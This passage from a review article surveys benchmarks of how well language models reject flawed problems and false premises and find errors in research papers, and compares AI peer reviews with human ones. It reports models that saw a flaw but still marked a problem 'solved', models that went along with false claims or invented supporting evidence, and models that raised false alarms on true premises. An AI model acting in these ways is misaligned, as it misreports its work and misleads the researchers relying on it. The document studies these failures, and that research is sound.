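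The prompt didn't warn the models about flaws and required them to finish with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. Sonnet 5.5 missed two, Claude Fable 5.1 missed three and Opus 5 missed seven. In all 12 misses the model stated the flaw, and in 11 it then solved a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved". On the beam problem, for example, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, set it aside and solved for a lifted beam.

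An engineer who read Fable's answer would learn about the bad reading, but a program that read only the status would miss it. In five of the 11 cases, the correction appeared only in the prose, outside the structured answer a program would normally use.

Weaker models failed for a different reason. Sonnet 5 rejected only three flawed problems, and on 14 others it made the relevant check but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it wrote that the gauge reading "directly confirms" that the beam's left end was still touching the bed. Encouraging the model to speak up wouldn't necessarily have fixed this mistake in reasoning.

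One run can also be misleading. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in another run with the same prompts about a day later. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its answers vary that much.

### Does more reasoning help?

Letting a model reason before it answers helps a little. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested six models available in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (A *presupposition* is a premise built into the wording of a question.) They took about 13,000 claims from health, science and Wikipedia and wrote each into five prompts, ranging from a plain question about the claim to a demand for an article supporting it, with citations.

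The models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims with reasoning on, and 28% to 55% with it off or at its minimum. Those averages include the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing. At the strongest wording, models with reasoning on still failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the false claims.

Some of the improvement came from agreeing less often with claims in general, including true ones. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B went from correctly disputing 55% of false claims to 67%, but its agreement with true claims fell from 77% to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, mostly on true claims (70% to 83%) and only slightly on false ones (72% to 73%).

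Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the reasoning models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model's reasoning showed uncertainty, but the model still agreed. In 43%, the model selected supportive facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always when the prompt had asked for a piece of writing. A scientist who asks for a paragraph arguing that a hypothesis is well supported makes a similar request.

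### Obvious nonsense and plausible mistakes

Models have become much better at rejecting nonsense. Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench* has 100 meaningless questions built from real technical terms. One is about "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases, although the pylorus is part of the stomach. The questions cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and use 13 techniques for making nonsense look legitimate.

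Three language models grade each response green if it clearly rejects the question, amber if it mentions problems but still engages with the premise, and red if it treats the question as valid. The graders agree about 80% of the time.

Arena, a site that ranks language models, published results in early 2026 for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of green responses ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude models held the top 11 places, and Anthropic's scores rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 79% for Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's scores rose from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. Google's best model, Gemini 3 Pro, also scored 48%, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%. Models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time before the last months of 2025, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*.

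More reasoning didn't reliably raise the scores, and for several families of models it lowered them. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever they are given, so they use the extra reasoning to construct an answer. This explanation would fit what R1 did with the yarn, but Arena's comparison doesn't test it.

The benchmark's grading is disputable. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on 8,000 published responses, argues that the benchmark mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of refusing to engage. A model that points out the nonsense and then tries to be useful gets amber. Notes from AI Engineer on a 2026 talk by Gostev give the opposing argument that a response can begin with a disclaimer and then accommodate the question anyway. This is the same disagreement as the one over Fable 5.1's beam, and the answer depends on who will read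 the response. The benchmark is also limited because all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Rejecting nonsense doesn't seem to predict how a model handles a plausible but flawed research plan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91% of the nonsense questions in BullshitBench but approved 63% of the flawed plans in SoundnessBench. GPT-5.4 rejected only 48% of the nonsense questions but approved 35% of the flawed plans. The two benchmarks don't exactly contradict each other, because GPT-5.4 was stricter with all plans and Sonnet was slightly better at telling sound ones from flawed ones. But someone who wanted a screener that approves few flawed plans, and chose between these two models by their BullshitBench results, would have picked Sonnet, which approved more of them.

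The results on the mechanics problems support this too. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed problems and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven, although a few months earlier Anthropic's models had been much better than OpenAI's at rejecting nonsense. A model can reject the pyloric database from the wording alone, but it has to calculate what the beam would do to see that the gauge reading is wrong.

Research questions can have bad premises that no calculation would expose. *Coherent, plausible, and wrong*, a blog post about research design, describes asking Claude for an index of how vacuous research articles are. Claude proposed six weighted components, such as a score for buzzwords, and a plan for checking the index against expert ratings. It didn't ask whether vacuity is a single, measurable thing. In a new session, Claude was told to consider first whether this was the right question. It then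 objected that "vacuity" lumped together several different problems, including recycled ideas and weak evidence, and proposed measuring something narrower. This is one person's experience with a few sessions, but the task is closer to everyday research than a problem about an impossible beam.

### Which explanations have been tested?

Li and colleagues suggest that models accept weak premises because training rewards complete answers to questions whose premises are correct. They didn't test this, but *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) tested one version of it. The researchers measured how often four models refused unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement finetuning, which rewards a model when its answer is right. The "tax" in the title is the loss of refusals.

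Another experiment suggests why models might object only when asked. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only half of the training prompts told a model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had learned to refuse only when instructed to.

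Ahn and colleagues tried to train a model to check for flawed premises on its own. They had Qwen2.5-72B answer the flawed questions and, separately, judge whether they were valid. They then trained it on both sets of responses, each response starting with a marker for "answer" or "diagnose", so that the model would choose between the two before writing anything else. Its success rate on FaultyScience without a hint rose from 10.8% to 67.8%. This supports the idea that the model already had much of the knowledge it needed, because it learned from its own judgments.

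The model may also have learned that questions of this kind are usually flawed, since the training questions came from the same collection. Scores on two ordinary reasoning tests hardly changed, but a version trained on GPT-4's responses gave a diagnosis instead of an answer to about 13% of the questions in one of those tests.

Training can't fully explain every kind of leniency. The Qwen3.5 model in SoundnessBench approved flawed plans just as often before it had learned to follow instructions as afterwards. But differences between models of similar size suggest that the details of training matter. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an on-device model that made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, 43 percentage points more than a comparable Gemma model and 56 more than a Llama model.

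According to Madiraju, models check whether they have enough information to produce an answer, not whether that information is supported. The Jones problem comes from an experiment that tested this on four small models, with 150 problems in each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether the added premise supplied a usable number and whether it concerned a person in the problem or somebody else. All the premises were equally unsupported. The models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say that information was missing when the premise was usable. When the premise concerned a person in the problem, the smallest Gemma model said information was missing in 85% of cases with a useless premise and 55% with a usable one.

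Those premises were unsupported but not false, and nobody had told the models to reject them. A further test on the smallest Gemma used false information instead. Madiraju altered or deleted one number in a worked solution and had the model continue. When the number was near the end, the model reached the correct answer 98% of the time if the number was deleted and 35% of the time if it was altered, although the model could have checked it against the problem.

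The pattern did not hold when models judged other people's work. Madiraju showed the models complete solutions and asked whether the answer followed. The largest, Gemma-4-26B, flagged 29% of the solutions that contained an invented fact but only 5% of those with a missing step, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The three smaller models rarely flagged either kind, and did so at about the same rate for both. Accepting a solution with a missing step can be reasonable if a reader can supply the step. Still, a model may miss different errors when it evaluates work than when it answers a question.

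Models may also be following the rules of conversation. People normally go along with what a speaker takes for granted, which linguists call *accommodation*. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses this idea to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Minerva's results fit this explanation well, since the model accepted far more falsehoods when they were presupposed in the prompt than when they were stated openly.

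Difficulty also matters. DeepSeek-V3 objected unasked to about 48% of the flaws in Li and colleagues' easiest problems and 29% in the hardest. Direct contradictions were generally the easiest flaws for models to catch, and errors in a half-finished solution were the hardest. But difficulty doesn't explain why o4-mini reported 4% of the flaws unasked and 74% when told to check the same problems.

Yang and Wang's results also show that the ability to solve a problem is separate from the willingness to reject it. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 hard mechanics problems and Opus 4.8 solved 19, yet GPT-5.5 was far better at rejecting impossible ones. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 did worse on flaws in simpler, single-topic problems, missing 23 of 60, than on flaws in the harder set, missing 12 of 90. The two sets contain different kinds of flaws, so this doesn't show that easy problems make models careless,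 but it is evidence against difficulty as the main cause of missed flaws.

The choice of possible answers turned out to have a large effect. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. They did not tell the models to check for flaws. Here are the results, out of 30 problems for most models and 16 for Sonnet 5, whose test stopped early:

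| Model | Flawed problems rejected: "cannot solve" / "flawed" | Valid problems solved: "cannot solve" / "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 / 30 | 28 / 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 / 30 | 24 / 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 / 30 | 29 / 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 / 15 | 11 / 7 |

A model that has worked out a corrected version of a problem might reasonably hesitate to report that it "cannot solve" the problem, and the option to answer "flawed" would remove that difficulty. The new options probably also prompted some extra checking. Opus 4.8 had usually not mentioned the flaw in the problems it missed earlier, but it rejected every flawed problem once it had the new options.

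### The cost of objecting more

The "flawed" option made three of the four models worse at solving valid problems. Opus 4.8 also raised two false alarms, up from none. Opus 5 was the only model that improved on both valid and flawed problems.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found the same trade-off with everyday and medical questions. They compared several ways of making small open models and Gemini 3 Flash catch false premises, including asking the model to look for them, checking each premise against sources and retraining the model. Methods that did better on questions with false premises tended to do worse on ordinary ones, because the models started "correcting" things that were true.

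The difficulty was in checking whether a premise was true. Without outside sources, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false premises in questions about cancer but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Searching the web didn't help, and extra reasoning lowered its acceptance of true premises to 22%. For simple general-knowledge premises, it accepted 74% of the true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen conclude that models tend to reject whatever they can't verify. This would be a serious problem in research, where many reasonable premises are too new or too specialised to look up.

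Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common bad premises are. The three researchers read 100 questions that people had put to a chatbot and judged that about 13 had false premises. They therefore scored each method as follows, where both scores run from 1 to 5:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false-premise questions + 0.87 × score on ordinary questions

Each point lost on ordinary questions then cancels a gain of almost seven points on the others. By this measure, the best method was to ask the question without any checking.

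That result doesn't transfer directly to screening research. If half of a lab's plans rested on a bad premise, the two scores would count equally. The formula also gives a needless correction the same weight as a missed flaw, but a scientist may lose only a minute to the first and can lose months of work to the second.

Constant needless objections do get in the user's way. In *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, Larson complains that models' responses keep returning to whether a diagnosis is certain after the user has moved on to its implications. Scientists often reason from assumptions they know to be doubtful, and a model can't help them do this if its responses dispute every one.

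## Do models find the errors in a finished paper?

Models find many of the errors that experimenters plant in finished papers, but far fewer of those that authors make by accident. Results also vary widely with the model and the prompt. On one set of astrophysics papers, the best system found 71% of the planted errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% when given a one-sentence request for a review.

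A finished paper gives an evaluator more to check than a plan does, because it reports numbers that should agree with each other and cites sources that anyone can look up. An evaluator can therefore catch some errors without knowing much about the field.

### How a planted-error test works

Zubeldia and colleagues, who published their test in November 2026, used 15 astrophysics papers that appeared online on 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from 15 July 2026. They chose papers newer than the training data of every model in the test, because a model that had seen a paper in training might remember the original wording and notice the change.

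They made four copies of each paper, left one clean and put four errors in each of the other three: one in the citations, one in the numbers, one in the mathematics, and one "general issue", which could be anything from a typo to a conclusion that contradicts the results. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form, making 12 errors per paper. The total is 357 rather than 360 because one astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors.

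One of the papers described a method that was about 200 times faster than the old one and cut a computation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The altered copy gave the new time as 6 minutes. Thirteen hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes, so a reader can find this error with simple arithmetic. In another paper, the altered abstract gave the number of dwarf galaxies as 140 instead of 14, although a table still listed 14. A third error changed 14.3%, a figure quoted from earlier research, to 16.5%. A reader would have to open the cited paper to be sure of catching that error.

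Language models wrote the edits, and a program rejected any that failed basic checks, such as whether the altered paper could still be turned into a readable document. Twelve systems then reviewed the copies, though one reviewed only the astrophysics papers.

Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different companies to judge whether a review had found an error. Each model was given the review and a description of the error, and the majority vote decided. When the vote was split or the models' answers were uncertain, one of the three judged the case again with access to the full paper. One of the researchers also judged the reviews of one paper without seeing the votes, and agreed with the models in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the models counted the error as found and the researcher did not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

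False alarms on the clean copies are harder to count because an unaltered paper may well contain real mistakes, and there is no answer key for them. The judging models' verdicts correlated at about 0.9 on whether a review had found a planted error, but only at 0.3 to 0.6 on whether a general complaint about a clean copy was mistaken. No human checked the verdicts on those complaints, so the false alarm figures are much rougher than the detection rates.

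### Three models and three prompts

Six of the twelve systems were single models without tools. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the papers twice, with a different prompt each time. The first prompt was one sentence asking for a journal referee's report. The second was 978 lines long and explained in detail which errors to look for and how. In a follow-up, the researchers tried a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error and gave a brief example of each.

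Here are the results for the astrophysics papers. The figures in brackets are the shares of complaints about clean copies that were false alarms:

| Model | One sentence | 471 words | 978 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% (8.7%) | 68.9% (17.1%) | 61.3% (3.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% (1.0%) | 52.5% (19.3%) | 53.3% (5.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% (7.0%) | 20.9% (27.3%) | 37.3% (5.6%) |

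Gemini found three times as many errors with the long prompt as with the short one, so its poor first result was partly due to not checking for them. Some models in the previous section similarly recognised a bad premise only when asked about it. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from the long prompt on these papers, apparently because it already checked the numbers and equations without being told to. On the machine-learning papers, all three models improved, GPT-5.5 from 64% to 81%, Claude from 44% to 72% and Gemini from 11% to 51%.

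For Claude, the 471-word prompt produced almost all of the gain on astrophysics, so most of the improvement came from telling it what to look for. But 17% to 27% of the three models' complaints with this prompt were false alarms, so they may have caught some of the extra errors only by flagging problems more readily. With the long prompt, only 3% to 6% of complaints were false alarms, and Claude and Gemini still found at least as many errors, which looks more like a real improvement in checking. The long prompt lost that advantage on the machine-learning papers, where 11% to 23% of complaints were false alarms with either prompt.

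The choice of model mattered even more than the prompt. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning, the field it was trained on. Its small size probably hurt its performance, but the result shows that a model can learn to write reviews without learning to find errors in papers.

### Running code and reading the cited papers

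Two of the other systems used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can read files, run programs and download papers. It ran on Opus 4.7, so comparing it with plain Opus shows what the tools added. On the astrophysics papers, with the long prompt, the tools raised the detection of numerical errors from 79% to 91% and of mathematical errors from 55% to 71%. They made no significant difference on the machine-learning papers, which contained fewer than half as many displayed equations.

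They didn't help with the one-sentence prompt either. Claude Code read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any multi-line programs. It found 29% of the errors, while plain Opus found 37%. With the long prompt, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 multi-line programs.

SKEPTHICAL, a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, doesn't leave this choice to the model. One part picks out important claims that rest on other people's work, downloads the cited papers and has a model compare them with the claims. Another has two models separately extract the paper's numbers, keeps the ones they agree on and checks the arithmetic in Python. A third tests equations with algebra software. Several models also read the paper in the ordinary way.

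Forcing SKEPTHICAL to open the cited papers made a large difference in astrophysics, where it found 47% of the citation errors. No other system in the main comparison found more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did.

In machine learning, SKEPTHICAL found 53% of the citation errors, while Claude Code and two of the single models found 58% to 60% with the long prompt and without opening any of the cited papers. The models' knowledge of the literature seems better in this field than in astrophysics. General knowledge was also enough to expose more of the errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. Zubeldia and colleagues counted 14 of these among the 45 citation errors in machine learning and only 4 among the 45 in astrophysics, but they estimate that this difference explains just a quarter of the single models' improvement.

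Overall, SKEPTHICAL found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found 61.3% with the long prompt and 68.9% with the 471-word prompt. The 1.7-point gap between SKEPTHICAL and the better GPT-5.5 result could easily be chance. SKEPTHICAL took about 24 minutes and $2.41 per paper, compared with a minute or two and about 50 cents for a single model. It also combines models from three companies, so its results may not be due entirely to its design.

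SKEPTHICAL's clearest advantage over GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt is its lower rate of false alarms. On the clean astrophysics papers, 2.8% of SKEPTHICAL's complaints were false, compared with 17.1% of GPT-5.5's. However, the researchers used SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics checker to decide which mathematical complaints were false. This very likely favoured SKEPTHICAL at least a little.

SKEPTHICAL found 31 mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers, but the report from its specialised mathematics check identified only 7 of them. Models reading the whole paper found most of the rest. When the checks on numbers and citations failed, it was usually because the system had never selected the relevant claim.

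### Why some errors are easier to find

With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, 74% of the mathematical ones and 22% of the citation errors. A numerical error usually conflicts with another number in the same paper, and arithmetic shows whether a reported error is real. Checking a citation may require a document that the model doesn't have.

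A computer can also confirm some kinds of mathematical error with certainty. If a theorem claims that all objects of some kind have a property, one object without it proves the theorem false. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) reports more than 15 counterexamples to conjectures and other open problems, found with OpenAI's GPT Pro over 12 months, and supplies code for verifying them. *From Euler to Today* (2025) describes an automated search of tens of thousands of mathematics papers for errors, which also produced explicit counterexamples to some of their claims.

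A model may complain about an equation without having checked it. Zubeldia and colleagues found that mathematical complaints about clean copies were the least reliable kind. Their judging procedure rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. Someone who uses a model to check a proof will probably spend time on objections that turn out to be wrong.

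An error's severity is also a poor guide to how hard it is to find. In machine learning papers, the more capable systems found on average 71% of the subtle general issues, mostly cosmetic slips such as typos, but only 45% of the clear ones, such as a method that doesn't match the results. A typo is visible in one sentence, but finding the mismatch requires comparing two distant parts of the paper.

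Missing text is even harder for models to detect, as *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* shows with deletions from psychology papers. The errors in that test came from a list of 62 types, ranging from faulty statistics to unsupported causal claims. In one paper, the experimenters removed a statistical transformation that the analysis required. In another, they cut the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

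In runs from March to June 2026, GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors, Claude Opus 4.6 found 59 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service that charges about $50 per paper, found 57. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study before collecting data) and that it reported every measure. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. The altered paper doesn't contradict itself, so a reviewer has to know what it should contain to notice the deletion.

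All the systems together found 93 of the errors, far more than the best one alone. Running the same model three times didn't uncover more, so the gain came from differences between the systems. Zubeldia and colleagues saw something similar with SKEPTHICAL and Claude Code. Both did well on numerical errors, but the ones they caught overlapped no more than chance would predict.

Using many systems produces more false alarms, which the psychology test didn't count. The 11 systems in its main results made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, and some are surely valid criticisms of the original studies.

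### Errors that undermine the main claim

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested models only on errors that would invalidate one of a paper's central claims. In its November 2025 results, GPT-5 did best on this difficult test, finding 39.1% of the errors, followed by DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 (35.2%), Grok 4 (23.4%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (21.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (19.8%).

Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list the main claims of papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference and alter the text so that a claim no longer held. They ended up with 713 altered papers, each with one error. The tested models could return up to ten suspicious passages per paper, most serious first, and got credit if any of those passages contained the error.

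This scoring rewards long lists. GPT-5 typically returned nine passages and Gemini 2.5 Pro only four. When Xi and colleagues counted just the first three passages, GPT-5's lead narrowed, with 19.2% against 15.7%. GPT-5's top-ranked passage was right only 9% of the time. The test had no clean copies, so it doesn't show how many of the other passages described real problems.

The scores are also low partly because of how Xi and colleagues chose the errors. They first removed those that a model judged too easy. Then they gave each altered paper back to the model that had planted the error, told it that somebody had broken a claim, and discarded every error it found. Gemini found 47% of the errors that reached this step and GPT-5 found 53%. The 39.1% is therefore GPT-5's score on a set without the easiest errors.

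Teo and colleagues kept easy errors in their test and graded errors by importance. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to map the claims, evidence and methods in each of 257 papers and link those that depended on each other. They then planted 1,164 contradictions, some in a main claim and others up to eight links away from one. The systems they tested generally found fewer contradictions the further they were from a main claim.

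Models catch the most damaging contradictions most often, which is encouraging. This may be partly because authors repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so changing one of these passages creates a conflict with the others, whereas an implementation detail might appear only once.

The system that found over 70% of the contradictions in main claims works in three passes. It outlines the paper, takes detailed critical notes, and then writes a review. The next-best system in the main comparison found about a quarter as many. The older systems ran on GPT models and the new one on Claude Sonnet 4, which explains some of the gap. When Teo and colleagues put Claude into one of the older systems, its results improved considerably, but the three-pass system still did much better.

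### Errors that authors made themselves

Natural errors differ from planted ones in ways that are hard to imitate. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) describes three natural errors in published economics papers. A 1992 paper gave a wrong proof of a true proposition, and a correct proof appeared only in 2023. Another paper used the word "bubble" inconsistently, and later work showed that its model has no bubbles in the standard sense. Tests like *FLAWS* plant errors by making a claim false, so they include nothing like the error in the 1992 paper.

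Natural errors can also lie in the hardest part of the argument, where a model is least able to check them. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) examines a mathematics paper that its authors withdrew because of a gap in the arguments for two central theorems. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported problems only in the third section, the only part that the gap did not affect. An expert who checked these reports found no mistake in one passage that a model had flagged.

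Both models are now old, and this is only one paper, but the case shows how a detailed complaint can mislead. The authors knew that their reasoning was missing a step, and no calculation would have exposed the gap. A reader who trusted the models' reports would have spent their time on the wrong section.

The low detection rates that Teo and colleagues reported for withdrawn papers also come from older models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes a newer test on 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis. The preprints contain 717 known issues, most of them drawn from corrections in later versions. For example, one proof applies an operation to an input for which it might not be defined, and another paper presents a formula as exact although it holds only in the limit. The test doesn't count typos or omitted routine algebra as issues.

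The test doesn't penalize models for reporting issues that aren't on the list. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other models reported between 2 and 7. The papers average only 3.6 known issues, so most of GPT-6 Astra's reports probably matched none of them. Some may be real errors that the authors never corrected, and others may be false alarms, but the scoring doesn't distinguish between them. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that this favors models that report more issues.

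Models have done better with *data leakage*, a common natural error in machine learning in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, examined a 2021 paper on recognising gestures from a drone, which used video of six people and reported about 99% accuracy. The 2021 paper appears to have pooled all the video frames and split them at random, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. Frames of the same people would then be in both sets, and a system could score well by learning how those six people move, without being able to recognise a stranger's gestures.

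Varga gave the paper to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5. All six concluded that the training and test data were not independent. They cited the almost perfect results and the nearly parallel rise in training and test accuracy.

The prompt made the flaw much easier to find, because it directed the models to the evaluation method and asked whether the results were free from data leakage. Varga did not report a comparison with a sound paper, so a model that reported leakage in every paper would have done just as well. Some of the models' training data may also have included criticism of this paper. The result suggests that a scientist who already suspects a particular flaw can get useful help from a model, but it doesn't show that the model would point out the flaw in an ordinary review.

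### Why detection rates from different studies can't be compared

GPT-5's 39% in *FLAWS* and GPT-5.5's 81% on the machine-learning papers of Zubeldia and colleagues might suggest that models became twice as good within a year. They probably did improve, but the tests differ so much that these figures can't show by how much:

| Test | Errors | What counts as finding one | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
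| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357, from typos to contradictions | The review mentions it | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning |
| *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* | 100 in psychology, including deletions | A comment matches it precisely | 71% |
| Teo and colleagues | 1,164 contradictions | At least one of four reviews mentions it | Over 70% for main claims |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 that invalidate a claim, with easy ones removed | One of up to ten passages contains it | 39% |

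Whether a model finds errors can depend on what the prompt asks for. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment by Liu and Shah in which language models found the planted errors in 7 of 13 computer science papers. Xi and colleagues point out that GPT-4 struggled with those papers when asked for a general review and did better when asked specifically for errors.

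*ProReviewer* (2026) reports much lower rates on another set of 115 papers, each with one error in a finding, result or conclusion. Seven reviewing systems listed the error among the paper's weaknesses in 2% to 27% of cases. The best system used a model with 8 billion parameters and outperformed systems that used a model with 397 billion. These systems were writing full reviews, which also have to make room for other criticisms.

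Comparisons within a study are safer because the papers and the scoring stay the same, but a system that makes more comments still has more chances to find the error. In the psychology test, the systems that found the most errors also tended to comment the most. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a count of false alarms, which only the test by Zubeldia and colleagues reports among those in the table.

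Human reviewers also miss many errors, so these rates shouldn't be measured against a perfect reviewer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises three trials in which reviewers for medical journals read papers with planted errors. In the first, 221 reviewers found an average of two out of eight, and 16% of them found none. In the second, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In the third, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only a little. These reviewers read different papers with different errors than the models did, so the trials don't show that models now check papers better than people do.

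## How do model reviews compare with those of human experts?

Judges comparing a model's review with a human expert's now often prefer the model's. King and Worthington (2026) compared 134 pairs of reviews in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, and the model's did better on every measure they built. Models do less well at rating a paper's quality. In *Second Opinions or Echoes* (Mueller and colleagues, 2026), the combined scores of eight models were only as good as those of two or three human reviewers.

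King and Worthington tested how well a review helps an author improve a paper, while Mueller and colleagues tested how well reviews help a conference decide whether to accept a paper.

### Paid experts against Claude

King and Worthington used all 124 eligible manuscripts submitted since 2019 to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. The 134 human reviews of these manuscripts are probably much better than those journals get from unpaid volunteers. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive comments. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

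*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, first with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, then with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the reviews in pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources.

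GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's review in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice depended on the order of the reviews. King and Worthington report that Claude's reviews ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the area. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs without knowing that a model had written any of the reviews. They chose Claude's in 26 of the 30 comparisons.

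Claude's reviews were more accurate too. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports an audit of the reviews that Claude wrote without tools. In the audit, 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) rated Claude's claims incorrect, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviewers' claims. Claude didn't invent any sources.

*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that Claude kept its lead among reviews of similar length, and also when the researchers had the human reviews rewritten in a model's style. This suggests that the lead was not simply due to a bias in GPT-5.5 toward long reviews or the way models write.

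None of these measures shows whether a review found the most important problem in a paper. There was no complete list of each manuscript's flaws, so nobody knows which ones both reviews missed. The audit marked a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so a trivial complaint, or one based on a misunderstanding of the field, could pass. The editors could not easily notice such complaints because they hadn't read the manuscripts.

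In a later check that included the manuscripts, GPT-5.5 still preferred Claude's review in at least 132 pairs. This is better evidence, but if GPT-5.5 tends to overlook the same flaws as Claude, it can't penalize Claude's reviews for missing them.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) lists other criticisms: almost all the papers were quantitative, a language model had generated the areas in which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and the editors probably weren't experts in the papers' subjects. King and Worthington describe a broader sample that includes formal models and purely qualitative studies, but a few such papers would not show much about how Claude reviews them. Erz doesn't doubt that language models write good reviews, and he uses them to review his own drafts before showing the drafts to colleagues.

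King directs the institute that developed rapidPeer. He and Worthington disclose this conflict of interest, though their finding that a model can outdo rapidPeer's paid reviewers does not favour the service. They did not track whether authors' revisions improved their papers, so even the claim that Claude's reviews are more useful rests on the judges' impressions of the reviews.

### Closer contests elsewhere

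Results were closer when scientists judged reviews comment by comment. In an evaluation by the developers of CMU Paper Reviewer, a reviewing tool, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers and the lowest-rated one on 73.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched or beat the top-rated human on 32.1% and 30.3%. These models are older than Opus 4.8, and the best of several reviewers is harder to beat than a single reviewer. The results may therefore be compatible with King and Worthington's, but they suggest that a win rate of almost 100% is specific to that set-up.

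Two comparisons at medical journals, both cited by King and Worthington, reached opposite conclusions. In Rajakumar and colleagues' 2026 study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles, the human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. In a cardiology study, *AI as a peer reviewer*, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above human reviews on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews came from models.

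The cardiology study used 40 manuscripts, of which the journal had accepted half and rejected half, and 77 first-round human reviews. The models worked in "deep research" mode, in which they search for and read sources before answering, and took two to six minutes per review. The two studies used different models and measured different things, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. Editors may well give high marks to a clear, methodical report that raises a narrower range of points.

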